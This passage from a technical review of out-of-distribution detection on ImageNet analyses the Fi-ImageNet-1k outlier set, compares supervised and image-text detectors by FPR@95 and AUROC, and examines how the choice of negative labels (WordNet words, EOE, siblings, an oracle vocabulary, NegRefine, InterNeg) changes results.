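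Two annotators first labelled every image independently as an outlier, ID or ambiguous. To call an image an outlier, they had to name the object and find no listed object anywhere in the picture. They could call an image ambiguous if, for example, its quality was too poor or the object had no clear name. Rozumnyi and colleagues accepted the labels on which both annotators agreed. A third annotator then joined the first two to discuss the remaining images, and any image on which the three could not all agree counted as ambiguous.

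| ReImageNet's verdict | Images | Outlier | Shows a listed object | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the ImageNet classes | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Not sure | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Even among the images that ReImageNet's annotators had confidently placed outside ImageNet's classes, 42% turned out to show an object from one of those classes. These images were unusually hard, so the rate is a poor guide to images in general. It does suggest that a single careful look misses such objects in difficult images, and most hand-checked outlier sets have had about that much checking.

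The 655 outliers belong to 522 classes. The annotators marked 358 of them as fine-grained, meaning the object is a close sibling of the class ImageNet assigned. Examples are a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx, a concert tuba labelled as a French horn and a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. The other 297, which the paper calls ordinary, got their labels through a looser association, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool" or a small waterfall labelled "valley". Animals make up 58% of the set, so it covers the part of ImageNet that ImageNet-OOD leaves out.

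### Results for supervised models

The ID test set is the 48,365 validation images left after removing the outliers and the ambiguous images. It includes the 962 images in which the annotators found a listed object. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detection scores on each of eight supervised models. The table gives each model's lowest FPR@95 on each of three outlier sets.

| Model | Pre-training before ImageNet-1K | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
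|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 59.4 | 64.1 | 80.2 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K labels | 32.0 | 36.5 | 73.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K labels | 26.3 | 35.5 | 69.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K labels | 24.2 | 33.5 | 69.0 |
| DINOv2-g/14 | unlabelled photographs | 29.3 | 40.7 | 68.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | unlabelled images, then ImageNet-21K labels | 17.0 | 25.7 | 67.8 |
| EVA02-L | unlabelled images, then ImageNet-21K labels | 16.9 | 18.8 | 65.0 |
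| DINOv3-7B | unlabelled photographs | 18.1 | 38.4 | 64.4 |

Moving from the ResNet-50 to EVA02-L cut the share of outliers accepted by 42 percentage points on NINCO but by only 15 on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Another 22 classifiers, with 5 million to 89 million parameters, did no better than DINOv3-7B. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K labels helped by an average of 4.7 points across seven pairs of otherwise matched models.

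The choice of score mattered less. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance were best for six of the eight models, usually after scaling all the feature vectors to the same length. At the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images, EVA02-L accepted 65.0% of the outliers with the best variant and 70.5% with the plain softmax score. The set looks less difficult when measured by AUROC. EVA02-L reached 84.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, about the same as its 83.3% on ImageNet-1K-OOD, the 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes from the audit. But at the same 95% threshold, it accepted only 48.2% of the outliers in ImageNet-1K-OOD.

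### Results for image-text models

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight image-text models with seven scores that use only the names on the label list. These included MCM, GL-MCM and the entropy of the softmax probabilities, all with a temperature of 0.01. The table gives each model's lowest FPR@95 and highest AUROC, together with its zero-shot accuracy on the corrected ImageNet labels.

| Model | Accuracy | FPR@95 | AUROC |
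|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 73.5 | 87.0 | 69.1 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 81.3 | 84.0 | 72.7 |
| AIMv2-L | 83.2 | 82.9 | 76.6 |
| MetaCLIP 2-H/14 | 86.6 | 76.3 | 79.8 |
| Perception Encoder-L/14 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 80.0 |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 88.5 | 72.5 | 81.1 |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 87.8 | 71.8 | 80.3 |
| SigLIP 2-g | 88.6 | 71.8 | 81.0 |

OpenAI's CLIP models did worst, with CLIP-B/16 accepting almost as many outliers as the 95% expected from random scores. The best newer models did better than the ResNet-50 and slightly better than SwinV2-B, without any training on ImageNet labels. Their FPR@95 was still about seven points worse than that of the best supervised model, but their AUROC was about the same as DINOv3-7B's (81.0%).

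GL-MCM gave the lowest FPR@95 for four of the eight models, and entropy did for the other four. Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest that the image patches GL-MCM uses contain a useful signal that the single image vector misses. This is only a possibility, since GL-MCM was best for only half of the models. Negative labels lower FPR@95 much further, to 51% for the best model with usable labels.

### Whether 655 images are enough

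SSB-hard has 75 times as many images as Fi-ImageNet-1k. Rozumnyi and colleagues argue that a small set makes the measured FPR@95 less precise but does not push it up or down. The threshold depends only on the ID images, of which there are plenty. Each outlier then either passes or fails, so the measured rate $\hat{p}$ is an average of n yes-or-no results, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE}(\hat{p}) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

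where p is the rate one would find with unlimited images of the same kind. For EVA02-L, with p at 0.65 and n at 655, the standard error is 1.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 61% to 69%. Its rate on ImageNet-1K-OOD is 16.8 points lower, or about nine standard errors.

They checked the argument by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 other outlier sets. For every model and set, the average over the subsets was within 0.13 points of the rate on the full set, and single subsets typically varied by 1.4 to 1.8 points. The subsets ranked the 21 scores in nearly the same order as the full sets but could not reliably separate the best few. This matters on Fi-ImageNet-1k, where the top two scores are never more than 2.6 points apart. The difference between DINOv3-7B (64.4%) and EVA02-L (65.0%) is likewise too small to be meaningful.

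The small set is in one respect better than its size suggests, because its images are spread over 522 classes. NINCO has nine times as many images but only 64 classes, and the best detector in its original evaluation accepted from 0% to 98% of the images, depending on the class. A different choice of 64 classes could therefore move NINCO's average by more than its image count implies. The formula accounts for random error but not for bias in how the images were chosen, which would affect a set of any size.

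### Not the hardest set for MCM

Fi-ImageNet-1k is by far the hardest of the sets for EVA02-L, but this is not the case for MCM. The table compares MCM's FPR@95, averaged over the eight image-text models, with the best result for EVA02-L. The last column gives the share of images in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found listed objects during their audit.

| Outlier set | MCM, mean of eight models | EVA02-L, best of 21 scores | Contamination found in the audit |
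|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 41.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| NINCO | 60.9 | 16.9 | cleaned by hand |
| SSB-hard | 78.2 | 33.1 | 41.6 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 79.7 | 65.0 | cleaned by hand |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 82.0 | 48.2 | 32.1 |

MCM accepts a larger share of ImageNet-1K-OOD than of Fi-ImageNet-1k, and its rate on SSB-hard is nearly as high as on Fi-ImageNet-1k. But about a third of ImageNet-1K-OOD and two fifths of SSB-hard show listed objects, which MCM is right to accept. If it accepted 95% of those images, the contamination formula would give acceptance rates on the genuine outliers of about 76% for ImageNet-1K-OOD and 66% for SSB-hard, making Fi-ImageNet-1k the hardest of the five. That assumption was too strong for EVA02-L. For MCM, Fi-ImageNet-1k is harder than ImageNet-1K-OOD only if MCM accepts more than about 87% of the contaminating images, which nobody has measured. Fi-ImageNet-1k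 is still the clearest evidence of the three, because contamination can explain so little of its result.

The fine-grained outliers were harder for MCM than the ordinary ones (83.1% against 75.6%), as expected if closely related classes cause the errors. But the ordinary ones were also much harder than NINCO. A cloudy sky, for example, is unrelated to wool but looked enough like it that several people let the label through. So part of the set's difficulty comes from individual pictures looking alike rather than from classes being closely related.

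EVA02-L's rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k is 3.8 times its rate on NINCO, while MCM's is only 1.3 times as high. Much of that contrast arises because NINCO is easy for EVA02-L, which learned from ImageNet-21K labels. The ResNet-50, which had no such pre-training, went from 59.4% on NINCO to 80.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. MCM's rate rose about two points less, from 60.9% to 79.7%.

### Where the design makes the set too hard or too easy

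Because Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of images that people mislabelled, its outliers are harder to detect than the unlisted objects a system would ordinarily meet. A crowd worker would have rejected a tractor offered as an electric ray, so easy outliers never reached the validation set. EVA02-L's 65.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would accept an unlisted object in use. The set does have one advantage over ImageNet-O and the hardest levels of Galil and colleagues' benchmark, which selected images or classes that a model was confident about, because no model's score decided which images it included.

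Errors in the training labels could make the set too hard for supervised models in particular. ImageNet's training and validation images were collected in much the same way, so some animals outside ImageNet's classes probably appear in the training set under the same wrong names. A network trained to label ocelots as tiger cats will confidently accept an ocelot as a known class. Image-text models are less affected because they did not train on ImageNet's labels.

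Volkov and colleagues' results suggest that supervised models like EVA02-L do learn some of these errors. On 2,763 validation images whose single correct label differs from the original one, EVA02-L was right 35.6% of the time and SigLIP 43.7%, although EVA02-L was three points ahead on single-label images overall. Correcting the labels of the whole validation set raised SigLIP's accuracy by 3.0 points and EVA02-L's by only 0.05.

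Wrong training labels can also weaken detectors directly. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) trained 396 classifiers on small datasets with clean or faulty labels and ran 20 detection scores on each. On CIFAR-10, replacing the clean labels with crowd workers' labels, 9% of which were wrong, lowered the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC from 96.1% to 87.9%. All the errors confused one listed class with another, and the outliers were unrelated to the listed classes, so the experiment does not show what happens when the training set contains unlisted objects labelled as listed classes.

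There are two reasons to doubt a large effect on Fi-ImageNet-1k. First, the ResNet-50 learned only from ImageNet's labels, yet it lost just two points more than MCM did on the image-text models when the test set changed from NINCO to Fi-ImageNet-1k. Second, Volkov and colleagues preferred renaming a class to fit its pictures over declaring the pictures wrong, so they probably included any mistake common enough to dominate a class in its definition. That leaves mostly rare mistakes, which a network had less chance to learn. Removing the mislabelled training pictures from a few classes and retraining would measure the effect properly.

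Setting aside the 980 ambiguous images probably makes the set too easy. Many of them must be pictures in which a trained annotator could not tell a listed class from a relative, and a detector is likely to struggle with them too. Excluding them also removes some hard ID images that would have lowered the threshold. Other images were damaged or showed no object, and a detector might reject those easily. The effect could be large. Among the images that the annotators could resolve, 40% were outliers. If the same were true of the ambiguous ones, there would be about 400 more outliers. At the same threshold, EVA02-L would then accept between 40% of all outliers, if it rejected all the added ones, and 76%, if it accepted 95% of them.

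A few of the accepted labels are debatable. The set counts a tayra as an outlier that ImageNet mislabelled as a weasel, but the tayra belongs to the weasel family, and a broad reading of the class name would include it. Bitterwolf and colleagues excluded the Sumatran orangutan from NINCO for a similar reason. Every such case makes the set look harder than it is, because a detector is marked wrong for a defensible answer. Rozumnyi and colleagues planned to release the images once the paper was accepted, which would let others count these cases.

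Requiring every outlier to have a name introduces another bias, because the annotators found many of the names with the help of GPT-5.4 and reverse image search. Objects that neither could identify were more likely to be marked ambiguous. The set therefore over-represents objects that these tools can identify, which matters little for MCM but helps detectors that compare an image with the names of possible outliers.

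## How the choice of negative labels changes the result

The scores in the last comparison used only the 1,000 names on the label list, and the best pairing of model and score still accepted 72% of the outliers in Fi-ImageNet-1k. Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested the same eight image-text models with different lists of negative labels added. Averaged over the models, the share of outliers accepted was 75% with one list and 14% with another. Changing the model had moved this share by only 15 points.

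### How NegLabel picks and uses its words

Most of these lists were used in the scoring formula of NegLabel, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*. The detector works in four steps.

1. It takes the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, tens of thousands of words, and turns each into a vector with CLIP's text encoder.
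2. It compares each word with every name on the label list. So that a few odd names cannot decide the matter, it ignores the 5% of names closest to the word and records the similarity of the next closest.
3. It keeps the 10,000 words with the lowest recorded similarity as negative labels.
4. It scores an image by the share of its total similarity that falls on the listed names.

With K listed names, whose text vectors are $t_c$, and M negative labels, whose vectors are $n_m$, the score is

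$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{\cos(x,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{\cos(x,t_c)/\tau} + \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\cos(x,n_m)/\tau}}$$

where τ is 0.01. The numerator adds up all the listed names, so a husky that matches "husky" and "malamute" equally well still scores high if both are listed. The published detector also splits the negative labels into 100 groups, computes the score within each group and averages the results. This limits the damage when one negative label happens to fit an ID image.

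A single good negative label can change the detector's decision, as in the invented example with the names dalmatian, tabby cat and fire truck. The Great Pyrenees had cosines of 0.26, 0.19 and 0.15 with these names, and MCM gave it a score of 0.999 at this temperature. With no negative labels, the NegLabel score is 1 for every image. If the label "Great Pyrenees" is added, with a cosine of 0.30, its term is $e^{4} \approx 55$ times as large as the one for "dalmatian". The score drops to about 0.02, and the detector rejects the dog.

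If we replace that label with 5,000 words unrelated to dogs, each with a cosine of 0.15 to any dog photograph, the Great Pyrenees still scores 0.92. The dalmatian half hidden by a fence, whose best cosine is only 0.22, falls to 0.18 because thousands of weak matches add up. The Great Pyrenees therefore wrongly ranks above the dalmatian, as it did with MCM.

NegLabel's selection rule tends to produce the second kind of list. ImageNet-1K contains more than 100 dog breeds, and the rule ignores only the 50 closest names, so the name of an unlisted breed will still be much too similar to the label list to be kept in step 3.

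Jiang and colleagues' own theory points to the same weakness. They treat each negative label as a yes-or-no question: does the image match this word? Suppose an ID image matches a word with probability $p_1$ and an outlier with probability $p_2$. Over M independent words, the outlier collects $M(p_2 - p_1)$ more matches on average, while the random variation in the count grows only with the square root of M. Measured in standard deviations, the gap is

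$$\frac{\sqrt{M}\,(p_2 - p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

More words therefore help as long as $p_2$ is larger than $p_1$. An image of a Great Pyrenees matches the names of ferns and furniture about as often as an image of a dalmatian does, so the two probabilities are nearly equal and 10,000 such words barely improve detection.

Even for distant outliers, a word is not useful just because it is far from the label list. Jiang and colleagues tested short lists on the four older far sets. The 100 words least like the ImageNet names gave an AUROC of 53%, close to chance, while 100 random WordNet words gave 90%, because the most remote words are far from every image, including the outliers. Choosing the least similar words helps only with longer lists. With 10,000 words, it brought FPR@95 to 25.4%, compared with 34.7% for random words and 43.9% for MCM.

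### Four kinds of negative label on the same 655 images

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared four sources of negative labels on Fi-ImageNet-1k, whose images ImageNet's makers had filed under wrong classes.

- **WordNet words.** They ran NegLabel's selection on 79,403 nouns and adjectives and kept 5,000.
- **EOE.** A language model, here GPT-5.4, reads all 1,000 listed names and writes 500 other categories. EOE also adds a penalty term to the score, but changing its weight moved the result by at most two points.
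- **Siblings.** GPT-5.4 writes 20 names for each listed class that a person could easily confuse with it in a photograph. The prompt asks for relatives at the same level, such as "dutch shepherd" for "german shepherd" or "ticket kiosk" for "cash machine". After removing listed names and their synonyms, this gives about 19,600 labels.
- **Oracle vocabulary.** The negative labels are the 522 true class names of the outliers.

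The table gives FPR@95, so lower is better.

| Negative labels | Mean of eight models | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP 2-g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 87.0 | 71.8 |
| WordNet words | 74.6 | 80.2 | 68.9 |
| EOE | 70.2 | 79.7 | 64.6 |
| Siblings | 58.6 | 73.4 | 51.3 |
| Siblings and WordNet words | 58.8 | 71.7 | 51.2 |
| Oracle vocabulary | 13.8 | 33.6 | 6.0 |

The first row shows the best of seven scores for each model, and MCM alone averages 79.7%. WordNet words improved on the first row for six models and were slightly worse for the other two. Siblings beat both WordNet words and EOE on every model.

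List size does not explain why siblings beat WordNet words, because lengthening the WordNet list from 5,000 to 10,000 words made the result worse for seven of the eight models. It could explain part of the siblings' lead over EOE, which had only 500 labels. Adding siblings also helped only up to a point. When Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled ten runs of the language model, the rate levelled off near 59% at 20 to 40 siblings per class and rose to 60.9% when they kept every name.

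EOE's results depend heavily on the wording of its prompt. EOE comes with three prompts, and the figure in the table is for the "fine-grained" one, which asks for object species missing from the list. The "near-OOD" prompt, despite its name, rules out siblings, because it asks for look-alikes that do not "belong to the same primary group" as a listed class. It gave 83.4%, worse than MCM, and accepted 94.9% of the outliers that the annotators had marked as close siblings, about what random scores would give. The fine-grained prompt is also unstable: its average over the eight models had a standard deviation of 7.8 points between runs of the language model, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 points for the siblings.

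Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the length of the WordNet list, the EOE prompt and the number of siblings using results on Fi-ImageNet-1k itself. All three figures are therefore probably a little better than the same settings would give on new images. The 16-point difference between WordNet words and siblings is too large for this to matter much.

### Which words help on which outlier set

The order changes on other outlier sets, and on one of them it reverses completely. The figures are again the mean FPR@95 over the eight models.

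| Outlier set | MCM | WordNet words | Siblings | Both | Oracle vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 41.8 | 1.2 | 40.4 | 5.2 | |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9 | 29.6 | 55.9 | 35.3 | |
| Textures | 55.3 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
| NINCO | 60.9 | 44.9 | 50.4 | 40.7 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 65.7 | 66.3 | 55.5 | 53.6 | 17.0 |
| SSB-hard | 78.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 22.9 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 79.7 | 74.6 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 13.8 |

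Negative labels from WordNet give almost perfect detection on the plant set, while sibling labels barely improve on MCM. This is probably because WordNet has many plant names and ImageNet-1K has very few plant classes. Plant names are therefore unlike most of the label list, and the selection rule favors such words. Later papers' examples of selected words include a genus of ferns, "dwarf golden chinkapin" and "velvetleaf".

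An experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports this explanation. They scored each image only by how many negative labels it matched, without comparing it with the listed names. This score reached an AUROC of 99.0% on the plant set but only 62.0% on Places. A score that does little more than detect plants can therefore get a near-perfect result on one of the most widely used far-OOD tests.

Siblings help little there because the siblings of household objects and dogs are mostly other household objects and dogs. They can also make detection worse, and on OpenImage-O and Textures the sibling list was more than ten points worse than MCM. A poor photograph of a listed class will often match a sibling's name nearly as well as its own, which lowers its score. The threshold must then be lowered to keep 95% of ID images. The new labels don't help detect outliers that resemble neither the listed classes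 nor their siblings, and more of these outliers pass the lower threshold.

The opposite happened on ImageNet-OOD, which is mostly man-made objects and food. WordNet words did no better than MCM there, while sibling labels gained ten points. NegLabel scored below MCM on ImageNet-X because of the same weakness.

The union of the two lists is the safest of these choices. It had the lowest rate on eight of the thirteen other outlier sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, including NINCO and SSB-hard. But its average across all thirteen was 46.8%, compared with 47.2% for WordNet words alone, so adding or dropping a single set could reverse the order. Such an average depends mostly on how many of the sets contain plants and scenes and how many contain close relatives.

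### What the oracle experiment can establish

Giving CLIP the names of the outliers predates NegLabel. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) gave CLIP-B/32 the 100 class names of CIFAR-100 as labels and used CIFAR-10 images as outliers. With only these names, the AUROC was 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names and scoring each image by the share of softmax probability on the CIFAR-100 names raised it to 94.7%. The researchers also sorted the images themselves, knowing the ten names, and reached about 96%.

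With the roles of the two datasets swapped, the AUROC was 89.2% without the extra names and again 94.7% with them. The AUROC with the extra names has to be the same in both directions, because the shares on the two sets of names add up to one, so swapping the roles only reverses the ranking. For photographs of house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

Fort and colleagues proposed this test for users who know the names of likely outliers but have no pictures of them. In their survey of CLIP-based detectors, Li and colleagues group it with NegLabel and EOE, which use guesses in place of the names that Fort and colleagues supplied.

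Rozumnyi and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their own version, that "the representation suffices, and the negative vocabulary is the bottleneck". With the oracle vocabulary, SigLIP 2-g accepted only 6.0% of the outliers, and five of the eight models accepted less than 10%. For the newer models, this rules out the explanation that a model accepts 72% of these outliers because it cannot tell a black-footed cat from a lynx. The claim that the representation suffices holds less well for the models that most papers test, since CLIP-B/16 still accepted 33.6% of the outliers and CLIP-L/14 accepted 21.5%.

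The second half is harder to accept as stated, because the oracle list contains all the right names and nothing else. A usable list would mix the right names with thousands of others, each of which can match ID images and push the threshold down. The 45-point gap between the sibling list and the oracle list therefore combines the effect of missing names with the effect of unnecessary ones. Rerunning the test with the 522 true names added to the sibling list would separate the two. If the rate fell close to 14%, missing names would be the main problem.

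Requiring every outlier to have an agreed name also favours the oracle, because an object without one cannot have an oracle label. A factory or a hospital may have many such objects. The sibling list may also have an advantage, because GPT-5.4 wrote it and helped the annotators name the outliers.

When an outlier set is contaminated, the benchmark counts some mistakes made with the oracle vocabulary as correct. With that vocabulary, the detector accepted only 7.5% of Textures, although the 2023 audit found listed objects in a quarter of the set. Many of the images containing those objects must have matched a texture name better than the object's name, so the detector wrongly rejected them.

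### Negative labels that fit listed classes

Adding negative labels close to the ID class names creates the opposite risk, that the detector rejects ID images because they match a negative label. *NegRefine* gives examples from ImageNet-1K. A photograph of a daisy, which is an ID class, has a lower cosine similarity with "daisy" (0.319) than with the negative labels "african daisy" (0.342) and "blue-eyed african daisy" (0.348). If these are the only labels, the NegLabel formula gives the photograph a score of about 0.03, close to that of the invented Great Pyrenees example. A photograph of a beach matches "costa rica" (0.315) better than "beach" (0.275), although it was not taken in Costa Rica.

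NegLabel's selection rule probably accepts types of daisy as negative labels, although they make bad ones. The rule ignores a candidate's similarity to up to 50 ImageNet-1K class names, and "african daisy" is close to only a handful because ImageNet-1K has so few flowers. Unlisted dog breeds would make good negative labels, but the rule excludes them because they are close to more than 50 class names. CLIP makes the daisy problem worse because it tends to match specific names more strongly than general ones.

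The method starts from the negative labels of CSP and changes two things. CSP is a successor to NegLabel that also builds labels such as "pinnate-leaved item" from adjectives and general nouns.

First, it uses a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, to check whether each negative label is a proper noun and whether it is a subcategory of any of the ten listed names most similar to it. This filter removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories, about 24% of the list. WordNet's tree could not replace this filter because it places "african daisy" beside "daisy" instead of below it.

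Second, it adds a score for images that fit a listed name and a negative label together. In a photograph of a bee on a flower, "bee" has a cosine of 0.302 and the negative label "tickseed sunflower" 0.319, but the text "bee and tickseed sunflower" has 0.344. The rise suggests that the bee is really there. For the five best listed names $t_i$ and the five best negative labels $n_j$, with $t_{ij}$ the vector of the joint text, the extra score is

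$$S_{\text{MM}}(x) = \max_{i,j} \frac{e^{\cos(x,t_{ij})/\tau}}{e^{\cos(x,t_{ij})/\tau} + e^{\cos(x,n_j)/\tau}}$$

It is 0.5 if naming the listed object adds nothing and about 0.92 for the bee. The final score is the NegLabel score plus twice this value. The table gives FPR@95 with CLIP-B/16 on NINCO, and averaged over NINCO, iNaturalist plants, OpenImage-O and the cleaned samples from the 2023 audit.

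| Detector | NINCO | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 79.3 | 52.6 |
| NegLabel | 68.7 | 35.1 |
| CSP | 68.7 | 34.5 |
| CSP with the filter | 65.9 | 31.9 |
| CSP with the joint-text score | 63.6 | 31.7 |
| Both changes | 62.0 | 30.1 |

The two changes raise the scores of ID images that had matched the wrong words, which allows a higher threshold. This improved the result on NINCO by almost seven points without adding any new names for outliers, so part of the problem with negative labels is the words already on the list.

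The result also shows why distance between words is a poor guide to choosing negative labels. Sibling and subtype names are both close to the listed name, but siblings make the most useful negative labels and subtypes are among the most harmful. Telling them apart requires knowing what the listed class covers. An African daisy, for example, could be a sibling or a subtype depending on how broadly one reads "daisy". The sibling prompt forbids subtypes, but Rozumnyi and colleagues' later check removed only listed names and their WordNet synonyms, so some subtypes may have stayed in. Running the same subcategory filter over the sibling list would be an easy experiment.

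### Choosing negatives with the help of images

*NegAS* (2026), a method for object detectors, still selects negative labels for their distance from the listed names. It has a language model propose labels, then keeps those with the lowest minimum similarity to the listed names. Taken literally, this rule compares each label only with the listed name it resembles least. With "dog" and "bus" on the list, "wolf" could pass because it is unlike "bus", despite its similarity to "dog".

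*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) argues against choosing negative labels by comparing words with words, because CLIP was trained only to compare images with texts. A word can be far from every listed name and still match a photograph of a listed class. In one example, a photograph of a triceratops matches "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matches "triceratops". In other examples, no single negative label matches best, but the sum of many weak matches outweighs the listed names, as it did for the half-hidden dalmatian.

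The detector InterNeg averages the image vectors of 16 labelled photographs for each listed class. A WordNet word qualifies as a negative label if it fits every class's average vector worse than that class's own name does. Names of sibling classes should often qualify, because "Great Pyrenees" is a worse caption for dalmatians than "dalmatian". But InterNeg then adds up each qualifying word's margins, meaning how much worse it fits than the class's own name, over all 1,000 classes and keeps the 2,000 words with the highest totals. A dog breed has small margins on more than 100 dog classes, so it will probably rank below words that fit none of the classes.

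InterNeg also collects negative labels while it runs. When an image scores 0.35 or less, the detector treats it as an outlier and searches for an artificial word whose text vector is as close as possible to the image's. If the word passes the same test, the detector adds it to the negative labels, up to a limit of 2,000.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of each idea on the four older far sets. Selecting words by images lowered NegLabel's FPR@95 only from 25.4% to 24.1%, and adding the artificial words lowered it further to 14.0%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the test images rather than from a better choice of dictionary words.

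On the near sets with CLIP-B/16, the full method raised AUROC from NegLabel's 75.2% to 82.2% and lowered FPR@95 from 69.5% to 65.4%. On NINCO its FPR@95 was 60.9%, only about a point lower than that of NegRefine, which uses no images of the listed classes. Xu and colleagues also report 60.1% for MCM on the near sets, nearly nine points below the figure from Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, so comparisons with MCM across the two papers are unreliable.

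InterNeg creates artificial words only from images that the detector already rejects, so a Great Pyrenees that the detector confidently labels a dalmatian never contributes one. The method can still help with unlisted classes that closely resemble listed ones if the detector rejects one clear photograph of a class and the resulting word then helps it reject poorer photographs of the same class. NINCO and SSB-hard provide many chances for this, with about 90 and 50 images per class. Fi-ImageNet-1k has only slightly more images than classes, so classes almost never repeat. Testing InterNeg on it would show how much of the method's gain on near outliers depends on seeing the same unlisted class repeatedly.
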